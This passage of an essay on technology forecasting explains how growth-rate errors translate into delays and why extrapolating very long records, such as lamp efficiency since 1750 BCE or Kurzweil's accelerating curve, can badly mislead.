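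An error factor translates into very different delays. For a technology that improves by 10 percent a year, being off by a factor of 4.5 means being off by 15 years. For one that doubles every sixteen months, it means about three. This is one reason why Kurzweil's forecasts for computing can miss by a large factor, as the one for 2023 did, and still be only some years late. (Fast technologies also tend to fluctuate more, so the advantage is smaller than it looks.)

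The formula assumes that the same process, with the same average growth, produced every year of the record. If one long curve did span 100,000 years, as in the last row of the table, it seems that the record would give the growth rate almost exactly, leaving only future shocks as a source of error. But if the growth rate has changed, older data make the estimate worse while the calculated error keeps shrinking.

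Forecasts from the long trend can be badly wrong, as lighting shows. Suppose a forecaster in 1900 had known the efficiency of lamps for every year since 1750 BCE, and that it had grown at the rates in Nordhaus's work, 0.04 percent a year until 1800 and 3.5 percent a year afterwards. Average growth over the whole record is about 0.13 percent a year, so the forecast would have been a 13 percent improvement by 1992. With yearly shocks of 5 percent, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.6. Lamps improved about 24-fold, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 21. A forecast using only the data since 1800 would have been about right.

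Kurzweil and Korotayev instead fit an accelerating curve to the whole record. This removes the assumption of constant growth but assumes that growth has sped up by the same rule since the first tools. The early data then help with a forecast for 2045 only if whatever sped up toolmaking in the Palaeolithic still speeds up computing.
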